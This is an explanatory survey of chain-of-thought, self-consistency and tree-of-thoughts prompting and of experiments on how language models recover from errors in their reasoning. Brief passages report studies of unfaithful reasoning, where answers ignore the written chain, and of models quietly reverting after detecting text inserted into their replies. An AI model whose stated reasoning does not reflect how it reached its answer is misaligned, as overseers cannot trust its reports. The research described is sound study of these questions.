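# How chain-of-thought, self-consistency and tree-of-thoughts prompting cope when reasoning goes off course

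## Three reasoning procedures and what each one fixes in advance

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In 2022 researchers showed that these models solve many arithmetic and logic problems more accurately when prompted to write out intermediate steps before the answer, and several procedures for doing this followed. The three best known are chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes one line of reasoning and then answers; self-consistency, where it writes many lines of reasoning separately and a program returns the most common answer; and tree of thoughts, where it proposes several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the best. All three are fixed prompting procedures, meaning that a person decides the form of the reasoning, such as how many attempts to make or when to stop, before the model starts. They differ in how much of the form they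 fix, which matters when a step goes wrong because only some forms include a point where a bad step can be dropped.

### How a language model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After the words "The study found that", in Barolo's illustration, "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of others. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and computes again with the longer text as input. The loop ends when the model outputs a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is therefore a product,

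$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta\big(x[i]\mid x[1],\dots,x[i-1]\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. Nothing in this loop deletes a token. A wrong figure in the third sentence stays in the input for every later sentence, and the most the model can do about it is to write something after it.

The program still needs a rule for picking the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same input gives the same output every time. It is a short-sighted rule: as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, taking the likeliest next token at each position does not in general produce the likeliest whole text. The alternative is to sample, that is, to draw the token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called the temperature. If $\ell_v$ is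 the raw score that the model gives to token $v$, then the probability of $v$ at temperature $T$, in the textbook form that Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives, is

$$P_T(v)=\frac{\exp(\ell_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(\ell_w/T)}.$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens that have probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T=1$. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 sharpens the split to about 94% and 6%, while raising it to 2 flattens the split to about 67% and 33%. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. At any temperature above zero, every token has a nonzero probability, so a long sampled text will occasionally contain an unlikely token.

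The prompt is the text that a user supplies at the start. A zero-shot prompt contains only a question and an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few worked examples, which are questions paired with answers. The examples work because the model continues their pattern; they do not change its parameters.

### One chain, many chains, a tree

A single notation covers all three procedures. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for the output and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the "thoughts" in between, each of them a coherent stretch of text that serves as an intermediate step. A model that answers directly draws $y$ from $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. Under chain-of-thought prompting it draws

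$$z_i\sim p_\theta^{CoT}(z_i\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_{i-1})\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n,\qquad\text{then}\quad y\sim p_\theta^{CoT}(y\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

Each thought depends on every thought before it, and the answer depends on all the thoughts. In practice, the model writes the chain of thoughts and the answer as one continuous text, without marking where one thought ends and the next begins.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more; how many apples does it have? The prompt first showed a solved problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the solved problem gave only its answer, 11, the model answered the apple question with 27. When the solved problem also showed the working (2 cans of 3 balls make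 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Here $z_1$ is the subtraction, $z_2$ is the addition and $y$ is 9. If the model had written 13 for the subtraction, it would most likely have added 6 to 13.

For self-consistency, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the same prompts and replaced greedy decoding by sampling. The model writes $k$ chains, each without access to the others, and the procedure returns the answer that turns up most often:

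$$\big(z^{(i)}_{1\cdots n},\,y^{(i)}\big)\sim p_\theta^{CoT}(z_{1\cdots n},y\mid x),\quad i=1,\dots,k;\qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max_y\ \#\{i : y^{(i)}=y\}.$$

The self-consistency experiments sampled $k = 40$ chains per question, with a temperature of 0.7 for the largest models. Sampling is essential because greedy decoding would produce the same chain 40 times.

Five chains on the apple problem might go as follows. The first subtracts, then adds, and gets 9. The second adds the purchase first (23 + 6 = 29), then subtracts 20, and also gets 9. The third starts like the first but miscalculates 23 − 20 as 13 and ends at 19. The fourth leaves out lunch and answers 29. The fifth gets 9, which wins with three votes. Only the final answers are counted, so a chain that reached 9 through two errors that cancel out would count as much as a sound one. Voting also requires answers that can match, and Wang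 and colleagues restrict the method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set. This includes numbers and multiple-choice letters but excludes most essays and plans.

Tree-of-thoughts prompting breaks the reasoning into pieces, called thoughts, which the model writes one at a time. Each node of the tree is a state $s=[x,z_1,\dots,z_i]$, consisting of the problem $x$ and the thoughts so far. Whoever builds the search has to decide how large a thought is, how the model generates candidates for the next one, how it evaluates the resulting states, and which search algorithm to use. The generator $G(p_\theta,s,k)$ produces $k$ candidate thoughts from state $s$, either by sampling them independently or by requesting a list in a single prompt, which avoids duplicates when thoughts are short. The evaluator $V(p_\theta,S)$ scores a set of states $S$. In Yao and colleagues' experiments,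 it was usually the same model with a different prompt. It can give each state a value, such as a number from 1 to 10 or a label like "sure" or "impossible", or it can compare the states and vote for one. The simplest search keeps the $b$ best states at each of $T$ steps. Another follows one branch deeper and backtracks when the score gets too low.

With one equation per thought, $T=2$, $k=3$ and $b=2$, the apple problem might go as follows. The model proposes 23 − 20 = 3, 23 + 6 = 29 and 20 + 6 = 26. The evaluator rates 20 + 6 = 26 as impossible because it adds apples eaten to apples bought, and the search drops it. The model then proposes three continuations from each of the two remaining states, including 3 + 6 = 9 and 29 − 20 = 9. The evaluator scores all six, and the model writes its answer from the best one. If each evaluation takes one call, the whole procedure takes thirteen calls,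 compared with one for a single chain and five for the five-way vote.

### The first results

The original experiments ran on models that are long out of date. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand, put them in front of each test question and decoded greedily. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, PaLM 540B (a Google model with 540 billion parameters) went from 17.9% correct to 56.9%, and GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters went from 15.6% to 46.9%. Most models below about 10 billion parameters did worse with chains than without, writing fluent steps that did not follow from one another. PaLM with 8 billion parameters, for example, dropped from 4.9% to 4.1%. Chains also helped little on problems that had little to break up. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without them on a set of one-operation problems.

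To find out why chains help, Wei and colleagues tried some alternatives on LaMDA 137B, a weaker Google model that solved 6.5% of GSM8K with ordinary prompting and 14.3% with chains. To test whether the extra tokens helped simply by giving the model more computation, they had it write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and it solved 6.4%. To test whether the reasoning only brought relevant knowledge to the surface, they had the model give the answer before the chain, and it solved 6.1%. These are low scores from a single model, but they suggest that the benefit came from writing meaningful steps before the answer, so that the answer could depend on them. That dependence also means that errors in the steps can carry over into the answer.

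Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the effect without worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed the whole text back with a second prompt to get the final answer. With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples still did better on the same model (48.7% and 93.0%), but they also found that worked examples help less when they come from a different type of problem than the test question, a problem the instruction alone avoids. The instruction did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

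A later prompt fixed a little more in advance. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked 100 arithmetic problems that GPT-3 had attempted under "Let's think step by step". It failed on 46 of them: 27 because it misunderstood the problem, 12 because it skipped a step and 7 because it miscalculated. Their replacement prompt tells the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. A longer version also tells it to list the relevant quantities and calculate carefully. On GSM8K, the original prompt scored 56.4%, the planning prompt 58.2% and the longer version 59.3%. Averaged over six arithmetic datasets, the scores were 70.4%, 72.9% and 76.7%. Planning first helped, though only modestly on the harder problems. It was unlikely to prevent many of the misunderstandings, since a model that has misread a problem will plan for the misread version.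 The plan is also just the opening part of the chain, and no later stage checks the work against it or revises it. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) still includes the prompt among its baselines.

Self-consistency, which added 17.9 percentage points to PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K, and tree of thoughts both build on these prompts.

### What is fixed, what is left open, and what fixing buys

| | Chain-of-thought prompting | Self-consistency | Tree of thoughts |
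|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a step | Open, though worked examples suggest one | Open, as in a single chain | The designer chooses it for each task |
| Order | Reasoning first, answer last, no return | The same within every chain | Level by level, or down one branch with backtracking |
| Number of attempts | One | $k$ complete chains | $k$ candidates from each state; a level-by-level search keeps $b$ |
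| Judge | None | A count of identical answers | Usually the same model, under an evaluation prompt |
| When to stop | When the model ends its text | When all $k$ chains have ended | After $T$ steps, or at a limit on the search |
| Left to the model | The whole content and length of the chain | The whole content and length of each chain | The content of each thought, and its score |

Chain-of-thought prompting fixes little except that the reasoning comes before the answer. Yao and colleagues note that it leaves the decomposition into thoughts "ambiguous", so a thought might be a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph, and the model may write two of them or twenty. Wei and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, because the model can spend more computation on problems that need more steps. Self-consistency leaves each chain equally open, but fixes the number of chains and the rule for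 counting their answers.

Worked examples narrow the form a model's reasoning takes, even when nobody intends them to. Wei and colleagues had three people write chains for the same examples in a puzzle that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. LaMDA 137B scored 99.6% with one person's chains and 71.4% with another's, against about 50% with none. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two of the co-authors failed to write any chain that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve it perfectly. Whoever writes the examples is in effect proposing a method, and the model tends to follow it whether or not it is good.

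In tree-of-thoughts prompting, a person explicitly designs how each type of task is divided into steps, called thoughts. Yao and colleagues used a few words per thought for crosswords, one line of arithmetic for a number puzzle called the Game of 24, and a whole paragraph of planning for a writing task. They advise making a thought small enough for the model to produce varied, promising candidates and large enough for it to judge whether a candidate leads anywhere. The number of steps also varied, with three for the number puzzle, a single planning step for the writing task, and five to ten for the crosswords. For the crosswords, they also barred later steps from changing a word already in the grid, to keep the search manageable. The framework is adaptable, as they claim, but the designer has to adapt it before the run. If the chosen step size doesn't suit a particular problem, the search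 cannot change it.

The main benefit of fixing so much in advance is that the amount of computation is roughly predictable. Self-consistency with 40 chains takes about 40 times as much computation as one chain. A tree search that keeps $b$ states per level makes at most $1+(T-1)b$ calls to propose thoughts and $k+(T-1)bk$ calls to score them, if each proposal returns $k$ candidates and each evaluation takes one call. For the apple problem that is three and nine calls, plus one for the final answer, or thirteen in total. The number of tokens per call still varies. Yao and colleagues estimate that a tree can need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a single chain. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the problem, and the procedure does not check this as it runs. On 100 questions from GSM8K, GPT-4 already got 86 right with an ordinary chain, and a small tree (five strategies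 and a vote, then five solutions and a vote) raised that to 90.

Fixing the form of a procedure in advance also makes it easy to run parts of it in parallel. The chains in a vote do not depend on each other, so running forty of them can take about as long as running the slowest one. The evaluator can assess all the states on one level of a tree together, though each level has to wait for the one above. The chains' independence also stops errors from spreading between them, but it means that what one chain gets right cannot be used to correct the others.

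The output format is also fixed, so a simple program can compare answers. In the self-consistency experiments, each arithmetic chain ended with "The answer is" and a number, which a parser extracted. This format makes voting possible. It also helps researchers, who can run the same procedure on two models, or with $k=5$ and $k=40$, and attribute any difference in scores to the model or to $k$.

### Models that write long chains unprompted

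Since late 2024, a growing share of models have been reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being prompted to. According to *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), OpenAI's o1 was the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning for this purpose, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first openly released model to match it. *SmartThinker* (2026) describes reasoning models as a mature paradigm among both open and commercial developers. These models differ from earlier chat models in their training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and the chat models before them.

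Reinforcement learning rewards a model's good outputs and adjusts its parameters to make similar outputs more likely. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero this way, from a base model and without human-written reasoning to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the reward came from simple rules, which checked whether the final answer was right (by matching it or by running the code) and whether the output had the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) recounts that the developers so began the finished model's training with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on selected outputs. Other developers take a shorter route called distillation, in which they train a smaller model to copy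 a larger one's chains of reasoning. According to Barolo, DeepSeek also did this, with about 800,000 samples.

Rules that check only the answer and the format don't fix the size of the steps or the number of attempts within the chain, so the form of the reasoning varies with the problem. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) contrasts the flexible length of R1's responses with the short and fairly constant reasoning of earlier models such as GPT-4o. The chains often contain passages that recheck or abandon an earlier step, although no prompt asks for them. Token use is also no longer predictable. Reasoning models can spend a great many tokens on redundant thinking, a problem common enough to be known as "overthinking", and some developers have responded by setting a fixed token budget again.

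None of this makes the older procedures obsolete, because they are ways of running a model and can be used however it was trained. A user can still sample forty chains from a reasoning model and take a vote. However, the bare instruction to think step by step has lost most of its use. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that it modestly improved the average performance of models without reasoning training but made their answers more variable, while reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20 to 80% longer. OpenAI advised users of its o-series reasoning models to leave the phrase out, according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. For GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, OpenAI goes further and tells developers to describe the outcome they want and avoid step-by-step guidance about the process, "unless the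 exact path matters".

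## Departure from the plan, recovery, and how they are measured

A chain of thought can go wrong in its plan or in the execution of that plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. If a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, the plan is to subtract 20 and add 6. A model that writes 23 − 20 = 13 has made an execution error, because the step is right but the arithmetic is wrong. If it instead writes 23 + 6 = 29 and stops, the error is in the plan, which omits the subtraction.

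A wrong answer alone does not show whether the plan or the execution failed, so Sinha and colleagues built a task that supplies the plan and tests only execution. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Two measures separate new mistakes from the consequences of old ones. Step accuracy is the share of updates that are correct given the total the model started from, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake so far. If the total should be 40 but the model has 50, and it correctly adds 7 to get 57, the step counts as correct although the task has failed.

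A departure is any point where the reasoning stops correctly following a plan that would solve the problem. In the example above, the model departed when it first wrote 50, and the 57 resulted from that.

### Slips, drift and unsuitable plans

The simplest departure is a slip, a wrong step inside a sound plan, such as 23 − 20 = 13.

A chain of reasoning drifts when it moves to a different question. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) use a problem about Jennie, who has 60 letters that need stamps and a separate pile of letters already stamped. She stamps a third of the 60 and adds them to the pile, which then holds 30. The task is to find how many letters the pile held at the start. A correct chain calculates that she stamped 60/3 = 20 letters, so the pile started with 30 − 20 = 10. Suppose a chain instead goes from 60/3 = 20 to 60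 − 20 = 40 and answers 40. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because both calculations are correct, but 40 is the number of letters that still need stamps.

The third kind of departure is a plan that does not fit the case, although it may work well on others. Worked examples can cause this because a model tends to copy their method. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) studied how far such methods carry over. They used Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in automated planning research in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement into another. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a stated order, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the rest in sequence.

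Stechly and colleagues wrote prompts that ranged from general to narrow. The most general just added "let's think step by step". Another gave worked examples that listed the state of the blocks before and after each action, a format that would suit any planning problem. A third demonstrated a method for every Blocksworld problem, which is to put all the blocks on the table and rebuild. A fourth showed only how to build one stack from blocks on the table, and a fifth narrowed this to stacks in alphabetical order. The worked examples used small stacks, while the test problems asked for stacks of 3 to 20 blocks. A program checked whether each plan worked. On 261 single-stack problems, the share of correct plans was:

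| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples in the format for any planning problem | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Put everything on the table and rebuild | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Build one stack from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Building a stack of twenty takes the same method as building a stack of three, so a model that had learned the method should have been able to build the taller stacks too. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns in the examples and that worked examples help only on problems close to them. The drop in accuracy with stack height supports this conclusion better than the table does. In the table, the rebuilding method,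 which applies to every Blocksworld problem, helped GPT-4 almost as much as the narrow method and helped Claude 3 Opus more.

Voting did not solve the problem. The researchers sampled five plans for each task to choose the most common, but the five usually all differed, so they had to pick one at random. With the single-stack prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 40.6% to 24.5% under voting, although Claude 3 Opus's rose slightly.

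Failure on tall stacks could also come from slips, since a longer plan has more steps to get wrong. Stechly and colleagues tested this with a second task, simplifying nested arithmetic expressions of up to 29 operations in which every intermediate result is a single digit from 1 to 9. Only 118 different one-step calculations can occur. Five models got all 118 right when asked them separately, but chain-of-thought prompting still did not carry over to long expressions. The researchers conclude that the models failed because they had not learned the procedure, not because small errors accumulated. The evidence does not fully support this, because a model that is perfect on isolated calculations may be less reliable on the twentieth in a long chain, where it also has to find the right bracket and copy the rest of the expression at each step. Chain-of-thought prompting did carry over to longer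 problems on the coin-flip puzzle, where GPT-4-Turbo, given published worked examples with at most four flips, did not fall below 90% accuracy until the problems reached 31 flips. These models and their scores are long out of date, but it is still difficult to tell whether a failure comes from an unsuitable plan or from accumulated slips.

### What counts as recovery

Recovery means returning to a correct line of reasoning after a departure. It is easy to confuse with other behaviour, because the final answer may be the same. Here are five ways a model might continue after writing 23 − 20 = 13:

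| Continuation | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "That should be 3", then 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | Explicit recovery |
| 3 + 6 = 9, without comment | 9 | Silent recovery |
| 13 + 6 = 9 | 9 | Luck, if the second slip just happens to cancel the first |
| 13 + 6 = 19, then "The answer is 9" | 9 | The answer ignores the written chain |
| "That is wrong", then 23 − 20 = 13 again, and 13 + 6 = 19 | 19 | Detection without recovery |

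An experiment that scores only the final answer would count the first four as equal successes.

Models can detect an error without recovering from it. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on chains in which a planted error was followed by a statement that it was wrong and then the correct step. They then had each model continue from the kind of error it makes without this training. On four-digit multiplication, a model from the Qwen2.5 family recognised 78% of these errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct the error, it repeated the same wrong step.

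A model is more likely to get the right answer by luck when the question is multiple-choice. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about an imaginary people of whom 30% own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct share with at least four is therefore 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The paper describes this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, its answer would have been marked correct despite the mistake in the chain.

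A model that ignores the chain is harder to distinguish from one that recovers silently. Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the model points out the error, redoes the calculation or states the correct value straight after the error. They call it unfaithful if the model reaches the right answer without any such text, which covers both silent recovery and ignoring the chain. After small planted errors in GSM8K problems, Claude 3 Opus reached the right answer 68% of the time, but only 3% of its responses contained a faithful recovery.

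The definition also has to account for wrong lines that the answer never uses. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) contains an example, apparently by accident, in an experiment that adds irrelevant remarks to a correct solution to see whether they distract the model. In the problem, Rachel is 4 years older than Leah and their ages sum to 34, so Leah is 15 and Rachel is 19. The added remarks place these ages in 2023 and then say that in 2025 Rachel will turn 22 and Leah will be 19. Both 2025 ages are wrong (they should be 21 and 17), but nothing in the solution depends on them. The chain therefore contains an error but no departure, so a model that goes on to give Rachel's age as 19 has not recovered.

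One practical test is whether the error would change the final answer if every later step were carried out correctly from it. Yee and colleagues applied this test by hand and discarded planted errors that failed it, such as changes to a step number or to the 7 in "horse #7". Without that check, an experiment would credit models with recovering from errors that could not have changed their answers. Because the test concerns what the error would do, researchers can apply it before the model continues. If the model later uses the stray figure of 22, the departure happens at that later step.

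### The standard test

In most experiments on recovery, the experimenter corrupts a step in a correct chain, removes everything after it and lets the model continue. The experimenter then compares the accuracy of these continuations with accuracy on the uncorrupted chain to measure how much harm the corruption did.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, applied the test to nine reasoning models, each continuing from its own chains. They selected 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine models had solved, along with smaller sets from science and logic. They cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and made one of seven changes there. Some changes were meant to be harmless, such as a paraphrase. Others added noise, such as random characters, or tried to mislead the model with a faulty step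 or an invented mathematical fact. One imitated drift by inserting the start of a chain about an unrelated topic.

The model then continued eight times from each altered chain. If $K$ of the eight continuations reach the correct answer, the problem counts as solved at least once when $K\ge 1$, by a majority when $K\ge 5$, and every time when $K=8$. The researchers focus on the majority measure, since one unlucky sample affects it less. These thresholds can make the same behaviour look very different. If each continuation independently succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of a majority is

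$$P(K\ge 5)=\sum_{k=5}^{8}\binom{8}{k}q^k(1-q)^{8-k}.$$

When each continuation has a success probability of $q=0.9$, the chance that a majority of the eight succeed is 99.5%, although the chance that all eight succeed is only 43%. At $q=0.3$, the chance of a majority is about 6%, while the chance of at least one success is 94%. A model can therefore have a majority score close to 1 while failing in one continuation out of ten.

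Aravindan and Kejriwal start instead from the written solutions that come with GSM8K. They give a model the problem and the first part of a solution, sometimes with an error such as 9 × 4 = 15, and ask it to finish. For a type of corruption $\tau$, they define robustness as

$$R_\tau=\frac{\text{accuracy after corruption }\tau}{\text{accuracy with the clean chain}}.$$

A value of 1 means the corruption did not reduce accuracy overall, though the model may have failed some problems it solved without the corruption and solved as many that it had failed. The ratio should be read together with the two accuracies used to calculate it. A model that falls from 90% to 45% and one that falls from 40% to 20% both score 0.5, but the first has lost 45 percentage points and the second 20.

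Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved, so they can attribute most failures to the change they made. They also limited how often the same answer could appear, because the 20 most common answers had made up 53% of responses, which would have rewarded guessing. However, using only solved problems leaves out the harder ones, where the models are most likely to depart from a good plan on their own.

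The location of the error also matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in the user's message and in the model's own output. The model can assess the user's mistake in a fresh reply, but it has to continue from its own. Results from one case may therefore not hold for the other.

### When an unchanged answer is not recovery

Lanham and colleagues studied whether models use their written reasoning at all. They tested an Anthropic chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampling 100 chains per question. In one experiment, they cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there.

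The answer often stayed the same. On three sets of school science questions, the model's answers with the full chain differed from its answers with no chain less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, they differed more than 60% of the time. Planting mistakes in the chain gave a similar ranking. Lanham and colleagues measured this effect with a score that is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged across all positions of the mistake. The score was 0.52 for AQuA and 0.07 for ARC Easy, the easiest science set. The model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right with or without a chain, so it had little need for one.

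When a model gives the same answer despite a mistake planted in its chain of thought, it may have settled on that answer regardless of the chain, or it may have corrected the mistake in the steps it wrote afterwards. Lanham and colleagues take the unchanged answer as a sign of the first, whereas a study of recovery would count it as a success. Cutting the chain short helps to separate the two explanations, because it leaves no room for a correction. If the model gives the same answer with no chain at all, as it usually did on the science questions, its success after a planted mistake is weak evidence of recovery.

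Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a different distortion in tests where the model reads a finished chain and then answers. The late steps looked important mostly because they included an answer the model could copy. GSM8K solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these chains, including that line, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy. When Garcia removed only the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 76.

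A more direct experiment kept the reasoning correct and changed only the last line to a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-3B gave that wrong answer 63% of the time, and the 7B version gave it every time. The 32B version did so only 1% of the time, so the problem may matter less for larger models. The problem also concerns how models use reasoning they are given more than how they generate their own. When Garcia interrupted the two smaller models' own reasoning and asked for an answer, they could give the correct one after the first step for fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

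Garcia proposes three controls for such tests:

1. Ask the question without a chain, and go ahead only if accuracy with the chain is significantly higher.
2. Record where the chains state their final answer, and flag it as a possible distortion if the place is always the same.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

For chains that end in an answer line, Garcia also recommends repeating the test with that line removed. The replacement text needs to be chosen carefully, because with one placeholder that mentioned verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers.

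The controls would exclude ARC Easy from Lanham and colleagues' tests, which seems right. They would probably also exclude LogiQA, a set of logic questions on which the chain raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. Planted mistakes still changed the LogiQA answers fairly often, because a chain can influence answers without improving them, and the first control measures only improvement. The answer line is a smaller problem for Lanham and colleagues' results than for tests on finished chains, because their model rewrote everything after the mistake, including the conclusion. Experiments like von Recum and colleagues' also delete the rest of the chain, but a cut at 90% may leave an earlier statement of the answer in place.

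### Planted errors, natural errors and hidden reasoning

Experimenters plant errors so that they know where each error is and what the correct step would have been. Wu and colleagues found that the errors models make by themselves can be harder to catch. After training on planted errors, their Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of such errors in small Sudoku puzzles but only 8% of the errors it was naturally prone to. For a Gemma model on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. The planted errors could closely resemble natural ones. When the researchers drew 10,000 planted candidates at each natural multiplication error, at least 95% of the natural errors had an exact match.

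The difference is probably in where the errors occur. A random procedure can put a carrying mistake into a sum that is easy for the model, where the wrong digit stands out. A natural carrying mistake occurs in a sum where the model gives the wrong digit a high probability, and it may well do so again when it checks. This would explain why the models so often repeated a step they had just labelled a mistake. The experiment covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and one kind of training, so the size of the gap may not apply to reasoning models. Still, it suggests that success on planted errors can overstate how well a model recovers from its own.

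Planted errors are also mostly slips, which are the easiest departures to create automatically. Yee and colleagues looked at 74 incorrect chains that GPT-4 produced naturally on arithmetic word problems. Only 7 contained a calculation error that later steps carried forward, like those in their experiments. They take this as preliminary evidence that their planted errors are realistic, but the other 67 chains failed in some other way. Misunderstandings also far outnumbered miscalculations among the GPT-3 failures in the Plan-and-Solve study. A model that does well on planted arithmetic errors could therefore still be poor at noticing that it has answered the wrong question.

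Another difficulty is that a model may notice that someone else wrote the inserted text. Wang and Mahajan (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, edited the replies of several models to include text that contradicted the models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual position without mentioning the insertion. Style differences mainly affected whether models flagged the text as foreign, while preference differences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual position. The study tested preferences rather than mathematics, but something similar could happen when a model has to continue from a faulty step written by another model. It might reject the step because it looks foreign, which would not help it with a mistake in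 its own style.

Reasoning models that keep their chains private are the hardest to test. Several commercial developers show users only a summary of the reasoning or none of it, so outside researchers cannot cut the chain at a chosen step and alter it. Von Recum and colleagues therefore used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Garcia also left out closed models, because their standard system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) often prevent the insertion of a conflicting chain. Aravindan and Kejriwal could include closed models such as GPT-5.2 because they supplied the partial solution themselves, but this tests whether a model can continue from someone else's faulty work. A model that reasons privately before replying may also solve the whole problem afresh, and researchers cannot tell from the visible answer whether it used the supplied chain.

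## How a mistake spreads along a single chain

Every mistake in a single chain stays in the text the model is continuing, so the chance of a correct answer depends on how often the model makes mistakes and whether it corrects them before answering. The best-known argument on the subject makes the simplest possible assumption about each of these factors.

### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, presented the argument at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes each token based on the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and the errors are independent. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs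 doomed at NYU seminar* quotes seminar materials in which LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The same reasoning works for whole steps, and Sinha and colleagues use it to derive how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the model never repairs an error, all of $t$ steps succeed with probability $p^t$. Setting this equal to a target success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives

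$$p^t=s\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $p=0.98$, a chain can run for $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.98\approx 34$ steps before its success rate falls to one half. With $p=0.99$, it can run for about 69. For $p$ close to 1, this length is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$, so the extra percentage point doubles it by halving the error rate. Doubling it again takes only another half point. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that a model whose scores on short tasks have almost stopped improving may still be getting much better at long ones.

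Applied to individual tokens, the argument fits badly with what models do. If each token had a 1% chance of error, a 1,000-token answer would have a 0.004% chance of being correct, yet reasoning models routinely write thousands of tokens and get the right answer. Either the error rate per token is tiny or one of the assumptions is wrong. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption. Applied to reasoning steps, the argument assumes that accuracy stays constant along the chain and that the model never repairs an error, and researchers can test both assumptions.

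### What repair changes

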